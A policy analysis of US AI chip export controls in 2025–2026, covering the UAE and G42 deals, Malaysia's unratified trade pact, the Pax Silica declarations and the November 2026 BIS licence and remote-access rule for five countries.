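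G42 and Core42 will lose their place on the list on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies by then or BIS has approved them again. The deadline gives the US government a second chance to examine both companies. But becoming US companies is the easier way for them to stay on the list, and it would not oblige the UAE to stop anyone else's exports.

BIS attributed the favourable treatment partly to the UAE's commitment to effective export controls, and said it works closely with Emirati authorities and keeps an export control officer in the country. But it also cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the decision as a reward for military support. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the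 UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral control regimes. BIS named no new Emirati law, so its rule is weak evidence that the offer of chips changed the UAE's export controls.

Senator Warren objected to the rule on other grounds. She said that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company, and she pointed to reported concerns about diversion to China. Because the agreement's terms are unpublished, its defenders have little with which to answer the concerns about diversion.

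### A dollar for a dollar

Press reports are much more specific about money. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years but did not break the sum down by project. The Star reports that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the US, and that the timing of later licences would depend partly on its investment plans. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, confirmed the general idea in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025): "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US".

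The reports disagree about what spending the UAE has to match. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a dollar invested in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home, which would include buildings, power and cooling as well as chips. The 35,000 chips in G42's licence were worth about $1 billion, according to an estimate in a Reuters story carried by KFGO. If the rest of the data centre cost another $1 billion, G42 would owe $2 billion of American investment under those terms, but only $1 billion under The Star's version, which counts only the chips. It is also unclear whether Saudi Arabia accepted the same condition, because Tom's Hardware applied it to the UAE alone in one article and to both countries in another.

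Such a condition raises the cost of the hardware by less than the amount invested, because the investor owns an asset at the end. Tom's Hardware counts the whole investment as a fee when it concludes that the hardware becomes twice as expensive. Suppose an Emirati fund puts $1 billion into American data centres that earn 6 percent a year, instead of the 8 percent it could have earned elsewhere. It gives up $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years, which adds about 20 percent to the cost of $1 billion of chips. If the fund had planned to buy those data centres anyway, the condition adds no cost and brings the United States no additional investment.

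Matching can therefore be an easy way for a rich state to meet its side of a deal. Malaysia or Indonesia would find it harder because neither has sovereign funds on the Emirati scale. Passing an export control law, by contrast, mostly requires a government to spend political effort and give up customers.

### The draft rule of early 2026

The Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. It sent a draft to other agencies for review in late February 2026. In March, after the press had described the draft's contents, the department confirmed "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach". The reported draft had three levels, measured in GB300s.

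| Size of purchase | Reported requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A quicker, simpler approval |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | Authorisation from the Commerce Department before applying for a licence, disclosure of the buyer's business, and possible inspections by US officials |
| 200,000 or more, for one operator in one country | Security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI infrastructure |

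Measured by TPP, 1,000 B200s equal about 2,300 H100s, and 200,000 equal about 455,000. The lowest level was therefore slightly more generous than the small-order exception of January 2025, and the highest began above the largest allocation that the 2025 framework would have given any company under a national approval.

More importantly, the draft, unlike the framework, had no favoured group, so a Canadian or Japanese buyer of 1,001 chips would have faced the same procedure as a Malaysian one. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* argues that such terms would give loyal customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The Commerce Department said it was not returning to the Biden rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

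The draft left a serious gap in alignment because it would have required commitments from host governments only for the largest projects, and known diversion schemes were smaller. A buyer with Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would not have had enough to require any commitment from Malaysia. It would have fallen in the middle tier, which called for closer checks, including inspections, but gave the host government no reason to admit the inspectors.

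The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system in mid-March, with no official reason given. A US official told Reuters that it had never been more than an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The article also suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance security against sales, which is plausible but is the writer's inference. The headline's "revokes" is too strong, since the rule never took effect.

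### Malaysia: alignment in return for lower tariffs

Malaysia's promise is public and far more explicit. On 26 October 2025, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Article 5.2 commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process, and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Malaysia would also cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List or US sanctions lists.

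This covers much more than AI chips. It reverses the principle Singapore relies on, that a country need not enforce another's unilateral rules. It also leaves unclear whether "in force" means the controls of October 2025 or whatever Washington has adopted since. On the second reading, Malaysia would have to follow each American change, including the restriction on remote access that BIS introduced a year later. The USTR's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions only "cooperating on export controls", which is considerably milder than the article.

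In return, Malaysia received a tariff of 19 percent and exemptions for 1,711 categories of goods, which made up about 12 percent of its exports to the United States in 2024. Its trade ministry said exports could otherwise have faced tariffs of 24 to 25 percent, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront*. The lower rate would have saved about $50,000 in duty on a $1 million shipment of non-exempt goods.

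The United States promised almost nothing on chips. If it finds that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls. The agreement contains no allowance, deadline or test. This is weaker than the offer of January 2025, which at least stated how far a cap could rise. Malaysia also agreed to facilitate, as far as practicable, about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025) objected that the agreement as a whole left Malaysia less room to make its own policy.

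The agreement has not entered into force. It takes effect only after both governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, as the trade ministry explained in Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026). Before they had done so, the US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used. The administration replaced those tariffs with a uniform 10 percent duty, so goods from a country that had promised to align its export controls faced the same rate as goods from a country that had promised nothing.

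On 15 March Johari, the trade minister, called the agreement "null and void". The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling* reported this as a withdrawal. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) more cautiously noted later reports that Malaysia was still waiting for Washington's next move. The second account has held up better, since The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that members of parliament would be consulted before any decision on ratification.

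Washington then found another legal basis for tariffs. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed duties of 18 to 25 percent on Malaysian goods over alleged excess manufacturing capacity, with a final rate due in early 2027. Johari, who had declared the agreement void, now invoked it, arguing that Malaysia had been the first to sign and that Washington had promised it a rate of 19 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. The agreement's text gives his argument little support, because Article 7.4 lets each side impose additional tariffs for reasons that include unfair trade practices and national security.

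In late November 2026 the agreement was still unratified, and only a 10 percent tariff imposed in July was in effect, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. Malaysia is therefore not yet bound to align its controls, though it may still face pressure to do so. *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that Washington has said it could raise Japan's rate from 15 to 20 percent if Japan falls short of its commitments, and it could use Malaysia's range in the same way. But if officials raise a tariff over excess capacity, they would have to make clear that better export controls could lower it.

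### What the deals bought

| Arrangement | What the United States gave | Promise on export controls | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Licences for chips in the UAE | G42 cut Chinese ties, removed Huawei equipment and agreed to follow US rules | A contract between the companies; BIS could withhold licences |
| UAE, 2025–2026 | Licences, then licence-free chips for listed buyers | A general commitment to effective controls; voluntary monitoring by G42 | BIS can change the list; G42's place expires in April 2027 |
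| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | A licence for up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting duties for Humain | BIS monitors compliance and decides on later licences |
| Malaysia, 2025 | Lower tariffs | Alignment with all unilateral US controls | Action under domestic law, normally after consultation; not yet in force |

The one country that promised in law to align its export controls received no chips, and the countries that did receive chips made their clearest promises through companies. This supports the criticism that money took the place of aligned export controls in the Gulf. Investment reportedly affected when the UAE got its licences, and the July 2026 rule cites investment and military help alongside export controls. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had urged Washington to demand more by requiring Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, but the July rule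 contains no such condition.

Defenders of the deals can point to results that a general rule probably would not have produced. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and agreed to show American officials who uses its clusters, which is more than most data centre companies would accept. Company-level duties also suit the Gulf fairly well, since a handful of large operators will hold most of the chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the capital and energy to build on a scale few other partners can match, so it made sense to negotiate with them individually.

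That defence is much weaker when applied to smuggling. The largest known diversion cases ran through Southeast Asia, where so many smaller traders and data centres handle chips that a promise from one national champion would achieve little. Washington made its most elaborate chip deals with countries that could pay, while Malaysia got only a clause in a tariff agreement, even though a change in its law would have closed more smuggling routes.

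The shortage of negotiators made it harder to do both. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review a licence application, and each can vote to refuse it or add conditions. Disputes can in theory go up to the president. Even with the president's attention, the UAE took 14 months to get from its framework to licence-free chips. If 20 governments each wanted a similar deal, and four teams of officials could each finish one a year, the last government would wait five years, and by then nobody would be buying the chips its terms covered.

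Trade negotiations suggest that such delays are normal. By late November 2026, Vietnam had been negotiating a trade deal for more than a year, and India had not turned its February framework into a final agreement. Different officials handle much of the trade work, so this is only indirect evidence about chip deals.

BIS partly avoided the problem in the UAE by shortening the procedure. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days whether to add a company to the list, and has to consult only the secretary of state and the national security adviser. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the new regime left no room for debate within the administration. Under the shorter procedure, the Defense and Energy Departments lose a formal chance to object to buyers whose links to China had worried officials before.

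The objection about capacity is stronger against negotiating separate deals with every country than against negotiating them with a few. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves proposed common rules for most countries and individual bargains with important undecided ones. Officials could manage deals with half a dozen governments, chosen for the amount of diversion through their territory as well as for their wealth. They could also start from a published list of minimum controls and negotiate only the exceptions and the number of chips.

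## The Pax Silica coalition and the licence rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, within about a day of each other, the United States signed a declaration with nine partner governments on protecting AI supply chains and announced that AI chips bound for five countries with a high risk of diversion would need licences. Singapore was in both groups. The declaration offers its signatories no chips. The licence rule makes the supply of chips depend partly on a country's export controls, as the 2025 offer did, but it does not specify how many chips a country would get for better controls.

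### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a non-binding, US-led partnership on the minerals, chips and AI models that make up the AI supply chain. It began on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a declaration with the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure, and was not trying to isolate any one country (VOA (2026)).

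Ten more countries signed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission announced the EU's signature the same day in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By late November the partnership had 26 signatories. Stanciuc reports in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) that members get access to shared investment projects and that the framework encourages them to coordinate their export controls. This is much weaker than Malaysia's unratified trade agreement, which would require Malaysia to match all unilateral US controls.

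A larger group of 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI policy in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to these 35 countries. The draft said that they could not take part in the American initiative and also join China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but not of a settled policy.

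China had launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 members, and it soon had 37, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, is the only country known to have joined both sides. Stanciuc reports that this alarmed officials in Washington.

If the United States enforced such a choice, it would add a condition that has little to do with smuggling. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia all belong to the Chinese organisation. Malaysia could account for every chip on its territory and still fail to meet the condition because it belongs to an AI governance body. Leaving that body would also be a public act against China, so Malaysia would have more reason to fear retaliation than if it quietly tightened customs checks.

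### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

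The full text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It uses "super intelligence", the term that the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". Illicit transfer appears only in the definition of sensitive technologies, which are those whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories declare that protecting these technologies is essential to economic security and "a shared endeavor".

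VOA summarises this as a promise to work together against theft and smuggling. That describes the aim fairly, but the text commits signatories to less. It doesn't oblige a government to put AI chips on a control list, admit American inspectors or answer a request for records. On enforcement, the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on their "respective policies", so each keeps its own law. Singapore could therefore sign without giving up its principle of not enforcing other countries' unilateral controls.

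The declaration does not promise chips either. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration specifies no quantity of chips, offers no easier licensing and gives signatories no preference over other buyers.

The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department listed five proposed subjects. Two of these, supply chain security hubs and the security and resilience of AI, could cover diversion. A working group could draw up the list of minimum controls that BIS never published in 2025. That could be slow, since CoCom's members took more than two years to commit to a common enforcement standard.

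### Licences for five countries

The licence rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that such shipments to the five countries did not need licences before. About 45 countries now face a licence requirement of this kind, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

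In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the diffusion framework of January 2025, including the national caps, the offer to double them and the exception for small orders. A university in Bangkok that could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the framework will normally need one for a single server. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

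BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it. This is plausible because Treasury Secretary Bessent had just publicly complained that Commerce was too slow to act on Megaspeed. But Commerce will still administer the licences, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on a department that did not write it.

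A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must then report each shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026).

The exemption shifts most of the burden onto local companies. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that it would fall on traders, on data centres with Chinese customers, and on telecoms companies, research institutes and state AI projects that want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider would be less affected. A government can therefore refuse to align its controls and still see American companies build data centres in its country, as in 2025. That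 could change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

An American headquarters also doesn't guarantee that a company is honest. A Houston company pleaded guilty in a chip smuggling case in 2025. The monthly reports would help investigators trace a similar scheme only if the supplier knew the real end user and named it.

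### How officials will decide

BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case. According to the National Law Review, it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors link chip access to aligned export controls more clearly than any other US rule now in force. A Malaysian data centre's chances of getting chips, for example, depend partly on how well Malaysia enforces its export controls.

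Under the November rule, a government that passes a new law cannot calculate what it will get in return, because BIS has not said what counts as effective or how much weight it will give to each factor. If BIS refuses an application after the law is passed, the government may not learn whether officials thought the law too weak, distrusted the buyer or had some other foreign policy concern. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, a government knew that its country could receive 790 million TPP, and up to twice that if BIS accepted its assurances.

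The cap had a weakness that case-by-case review avoids. Doubling it was worth nothing to a country whose companies wanted fewer chips than the original cap allowed. Every non-American buyer in the five countries now needs a licence, so a better approval rate has some value however small the market is. If companies want *D* chips and alignment raises the share that officials approve from *a* to *b*, the country gains

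*D* × (*b* − *a*)

chips. The table compares this with the gain from doubling a cap of 50,000 H100s. The approval rates are invented, and the example leaves out American-owned buyers and the old exception for small orders.

| H100s that local companies want | Gain from doubling the cap | Gain if approvals rise from 60 to 90 percent | Gain if approvals rise from 85 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
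| 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 120,000 | 50,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 |

Unlike the framework, the November rule offers the smaller country a reward. The larger country's reward could be a little smaller than a doubled cap or almost nothing, and its ministers cannot know which. A cautious government will assume something near the low end, which lowers *p*, the chance in the partner's calculation that the chips arrive because of the agreement.

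Discretion has other advantages for the United States. Officials can approve more chips as diversion falls and fewer as it rises without rewriting a rule, and they can see results before committing to a large allowance. They can also treat Singapore and Indonesia differently even though both are on the same list. Local companies have a new reason to lobby for enforcement. A Malaysian data centre owner who opposed customer checks last year may want them now if BIS refuses licences because Malaysia has none.

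But even a country that earned a 100 percent approval rate would get no more chips than it could import before 19 November, and it would get them later. Hendrichs expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and he told CNA that lenders hold back financing when a borrower cannot say when its chips will arrive. A published cap with a presumption of approval would have given those lenders some basis for planning.

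### What changed for the United Arab Emirates

Law firms' summaries differ on how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the country among the destinations facing a new licence requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a requirement carried over from the July 2026 rule, and Legal 500 reports that the country keeps its favourable treatment.

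The regulatory history supports the second account. Buyers in the UAE have needed licences since October 2023, and the July rule lifted that requirement only for listed buyers, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains. In November BIS deleted the framework's worldwide licence requirement and went back to a list of country groups. The UAE no longer belonged to any of those groups, so BIS had to name it separately to keep the July arrangement. The wording is new, but a company in Abu Dhabi that wants to receive chips is in practically the same position as before the November rule.

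One change was the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which applies in the UAE as it does everywhere else. Legal 500 notes that approval for licence-free deliveries does not override this control.

The five newly listed countries now face a stricter default than the UAE.

| Destination | How BIS treats an ordinary local buyer of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Restricted countries | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for H200-class and weaker chips bound for China and Macau |
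| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case-by-case review |
| Other countries under a licence requirement since 2023, such as Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval; no licence for listed buyers |
| Most other countries | No licence required because of the destination |

The exemption for American-owned buyers applies only to the five countries, which gives them one advantage over Saudi Arabia. But a locally owned company can now build more easily in Riyadh than in Singapore. The known smuggling routes through Southeast Asia justify some of that difference, but they do much less to explain why BIS listed Brazil.

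The terms also differ on investment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the UAE reaffirmed in July its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The listed factors for the five do not include investment, though "foreign policy interests" is broad enough to cover it.

### Getting off the list, and the threat of worse

Under the rule, the commerce secretary can add a country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A&O Shearman, WilmerHale and the National Law Review all describe this power, but none of them mentions a test or procedure for removing a country. Removal is possible, because BIS can amend its own regulations at any time, but a government that improves its controls has no standard to cite when it asks to be removed. The 2025 framework had the same fault for countries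 that hoped to join the favoured group.

The UAE's promotion in July shows that BIS is willing to improve a country's status, but it is an awkward precedent for Malaysia or Indonesia. If the UAE earned its promotion through military help and investment, a better customs service will not be enough to earn them the same.

BIS was more explicit about penalties. It wrote that it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences that include:

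- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

These threats are more credible than the Battle Act's because BIS can match them to the offence. Blacklisting three traders in Johor is a proportionate response to a small failure, and import restrictions could follow a large one. The word "tolerate" is a problem, however, because a government that lacks the power to inspect data centres might seem to tolerate evasion it cannot see, while one that investigates energetically will find more evasion for Washington to complain about. Unless BIS takes effort into account, a partner could do better by not investigating.

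The threats may also not last. President Trump travelled to China for a summit the same week, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the investment company eToro, suggested to CNA that the rule could give Washington new leverage with Beijing. If the administration gave up the rule in a deal with China, a partner that had already turned away its Chinese customers would have gained nothing by doing so.

### Computing power for rent

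The other main part of the rule covers remote access. A licence is now required to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. In chips, this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 333 B200s. WilmerHale point out that the framework let a buyer import more than twice as much as a low-volume order.

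On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up the computing power that all such customers can access at a site. A data centre in Johor that rents 700 H100s to one Chinese company and 100 to another would therefore exceed the threshold, with 12.7 million TPP. BIS also adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which pool their resources or share workloads. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at every site. Those chips would be enough to run a model for many users, but they would be much less useful for training one, because the sites would have to work together and would then count as linked.

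The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years after installing its servers, the operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the servers. American-owned data centres are not exempt from this part of the rule. It also covers indirect access, such as a Singaporean company that trains models on behalf of a Chinese one. BIS made an exception for systems used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese retailer can still use rented American chips to rank its goods. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

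A data centre that already gives restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. BIS will again review applications case by case. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision after 90 days.

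Suppliers must do most of the checking. Before shipping, they have to find out how the data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. A Malaysian operator that honours its confidentiality agreements with customers may therefore be unable to buy more chips. The United States has in effect introduced customer checks in Malaysia without waiting for the Malaysian parliament, though it would still need Malaysia's help to verify the answers.

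BIS also now maintains that its existing controls already covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including when that company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Many operators had thought such rentals were lawful, and Holland & Knight puts "clarification" in quotation marks when describing the change.

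### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip moves none of these. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale add that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this authority. Congress has not passed it. A company that challenged the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that it lacks the authority now.

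BIS answers that it is regulating the hardware. It has long refused licences because of a buyer's intended use of an item, and the rule treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation. The argument is strong for new shipments, where BIS is only attaching a condition to an actual export. It is weaker when the owner of a server that has been in the same rack since 2024 signs a new customer. It is weakest for existing rental contracts. WilmerHale note that BIS did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing to serve its customers without a licence.

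In practice BIS may not need to win that argument, because an operator that ignores the deadline risks losing its supply of new chips, and few data centre businesses can survive for long without them. This risk would matter less to a large operator with no plans to expand.

The doubt makes partners' own laws more valuable to the United States. Malaysia could regulate rental on its territory under domestic law with no question about jurisdiction, and that law would survive if an American court struck down part of the BIS rule. This gives Malaysia something to bargain with when it drafts its data centre bill for 2027. Under the BIS rule as published, a partner that passed such a law would gain only the chance of a better approval rate.

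### Singapore's two lists

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) has the same date, though another copy on the bureau's website is dated 16 November. Singapore therefore joined a statement on protecting sensitive technology at most about a day before the United States named it as a place where such technology was likely to leak.

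The State Department organised the declaration, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Signing the declaration also did not settle whether a country belonged on the rule's list, since a government can sincerely oppose smuggling while a great deal of it passes through its companies' books. Singapore was the only one of the ten signatories among the five additions to the list, which fits an assessment based on diversion. If signing a non-binding text had been enough to keep Singapore off the list, other governments would have learned that they could avoid controls without enforcing anything.

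The sequence looks worse from Singapore's side. Singapore joined Pax Silica on the first day, accompanied American officers on their inspection of Megaspeed, and charged several people and companies over server sales. It now has the same formal status as Indonesia, which has done much less. Israel also signed the declaration, yet Holland & Knight warn that its chip designers face immediate disruption under the rule's separate provisions on chip manufacturing, unless they already have BIS approval. A government deciding whether to join Pax Silica can reasonably conclude that membership does not protect its access to chips.

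Approval rates will matter more than the list. BIS has said it will weigh cooperation, and Singapore has a longer record of cooperation than the other four. If BIS approves Singaporean applications quickly and Indonesian ones slowly, the condition will have some force despite its vagueness. If both countries wait equally long, other partners will have little reason to copy Singapore.

### The governments' responses

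Singapore responded fastest. On 17 November, Prime Minister Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in the city. He thought Singapore could manage losing some transshipment business and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres. The same day, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to HeadTopics, they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. The statement gave no quantities or dates. The UAE's list of approved buyers is one model the two governments could use. It would suit Singapore fairly well because the government says it already knows how chips in the country's data centres are deployed.

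Meanwhile, The Business Times reported that shipments were stalling as companies worked out what documents they needed. Nvidia and other suppliers had reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, though the government called those reports unconfirmed.

Malaysia accepted the rule in part. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari, said data centre operators should comply, but he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. Even with its planned disclosure law, Malaysia would help enforce American restrictions without adopting its own restriction on renting to Chinese companies.

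Indonesia was more guarded. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, its government said it was reviewing the measure, consulting industry and open to "technical dialogue" about how the rule would apply and how legitimate users could keep their access. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, urged the government to examine its import data to find out how many AI chips the country buys, who uses them and in which data centres. That would be an easy first step, and it would give Indonesia concrete evidence to show BIS when officials judge how effective the country's controls are.

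Neither Thailand nor Brazil is known to have made an offer comparable to Singapore's. Thailand has especially far to go because it has not fully implemented its own export control framework. Brazil is far from the known smuggling routes and belongs to China's AI organisation, so it may see less reason than the Southeast Asian countries to change its laws for a reward that BIS has not specified.
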